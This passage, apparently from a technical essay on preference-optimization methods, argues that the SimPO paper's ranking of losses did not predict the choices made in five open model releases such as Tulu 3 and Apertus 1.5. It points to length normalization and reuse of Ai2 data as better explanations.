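The SimPO paper ranks SimPO first, but none of the five releases uses it. This ranking failed most clearly for Tulu 3, and different preference data can't explain that failure because the Tulu 3 test also used UltraFeedback. A team relying on Gorbatovski and colleagues' UltraFeedback results would not have chosen APO-Zero either.

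The SimPO paper's ablation was a better guide to developers' choices than its ranking. Without length normalization, SimPO lost its lead over DPO, and the Tulu 3 and Apertus 1.5 teams both added length normalization to DPO. They did not adopt SimPO's other claimed advantage, training without a reference model. Lambert and colleagues had saved the same memory under DPO by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them.

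The five releases are not five independent pieces of evidence for DPO, because three come from Ai2 and the other two reuse its prompts or preference pairs. Xu and colleagues also cite Tulu 3 for the length-normalized loss. A team that inherits working DPO code and settings needs a large measured gain to justify switching, and most gaps between well-tuned losses have been a point or two.
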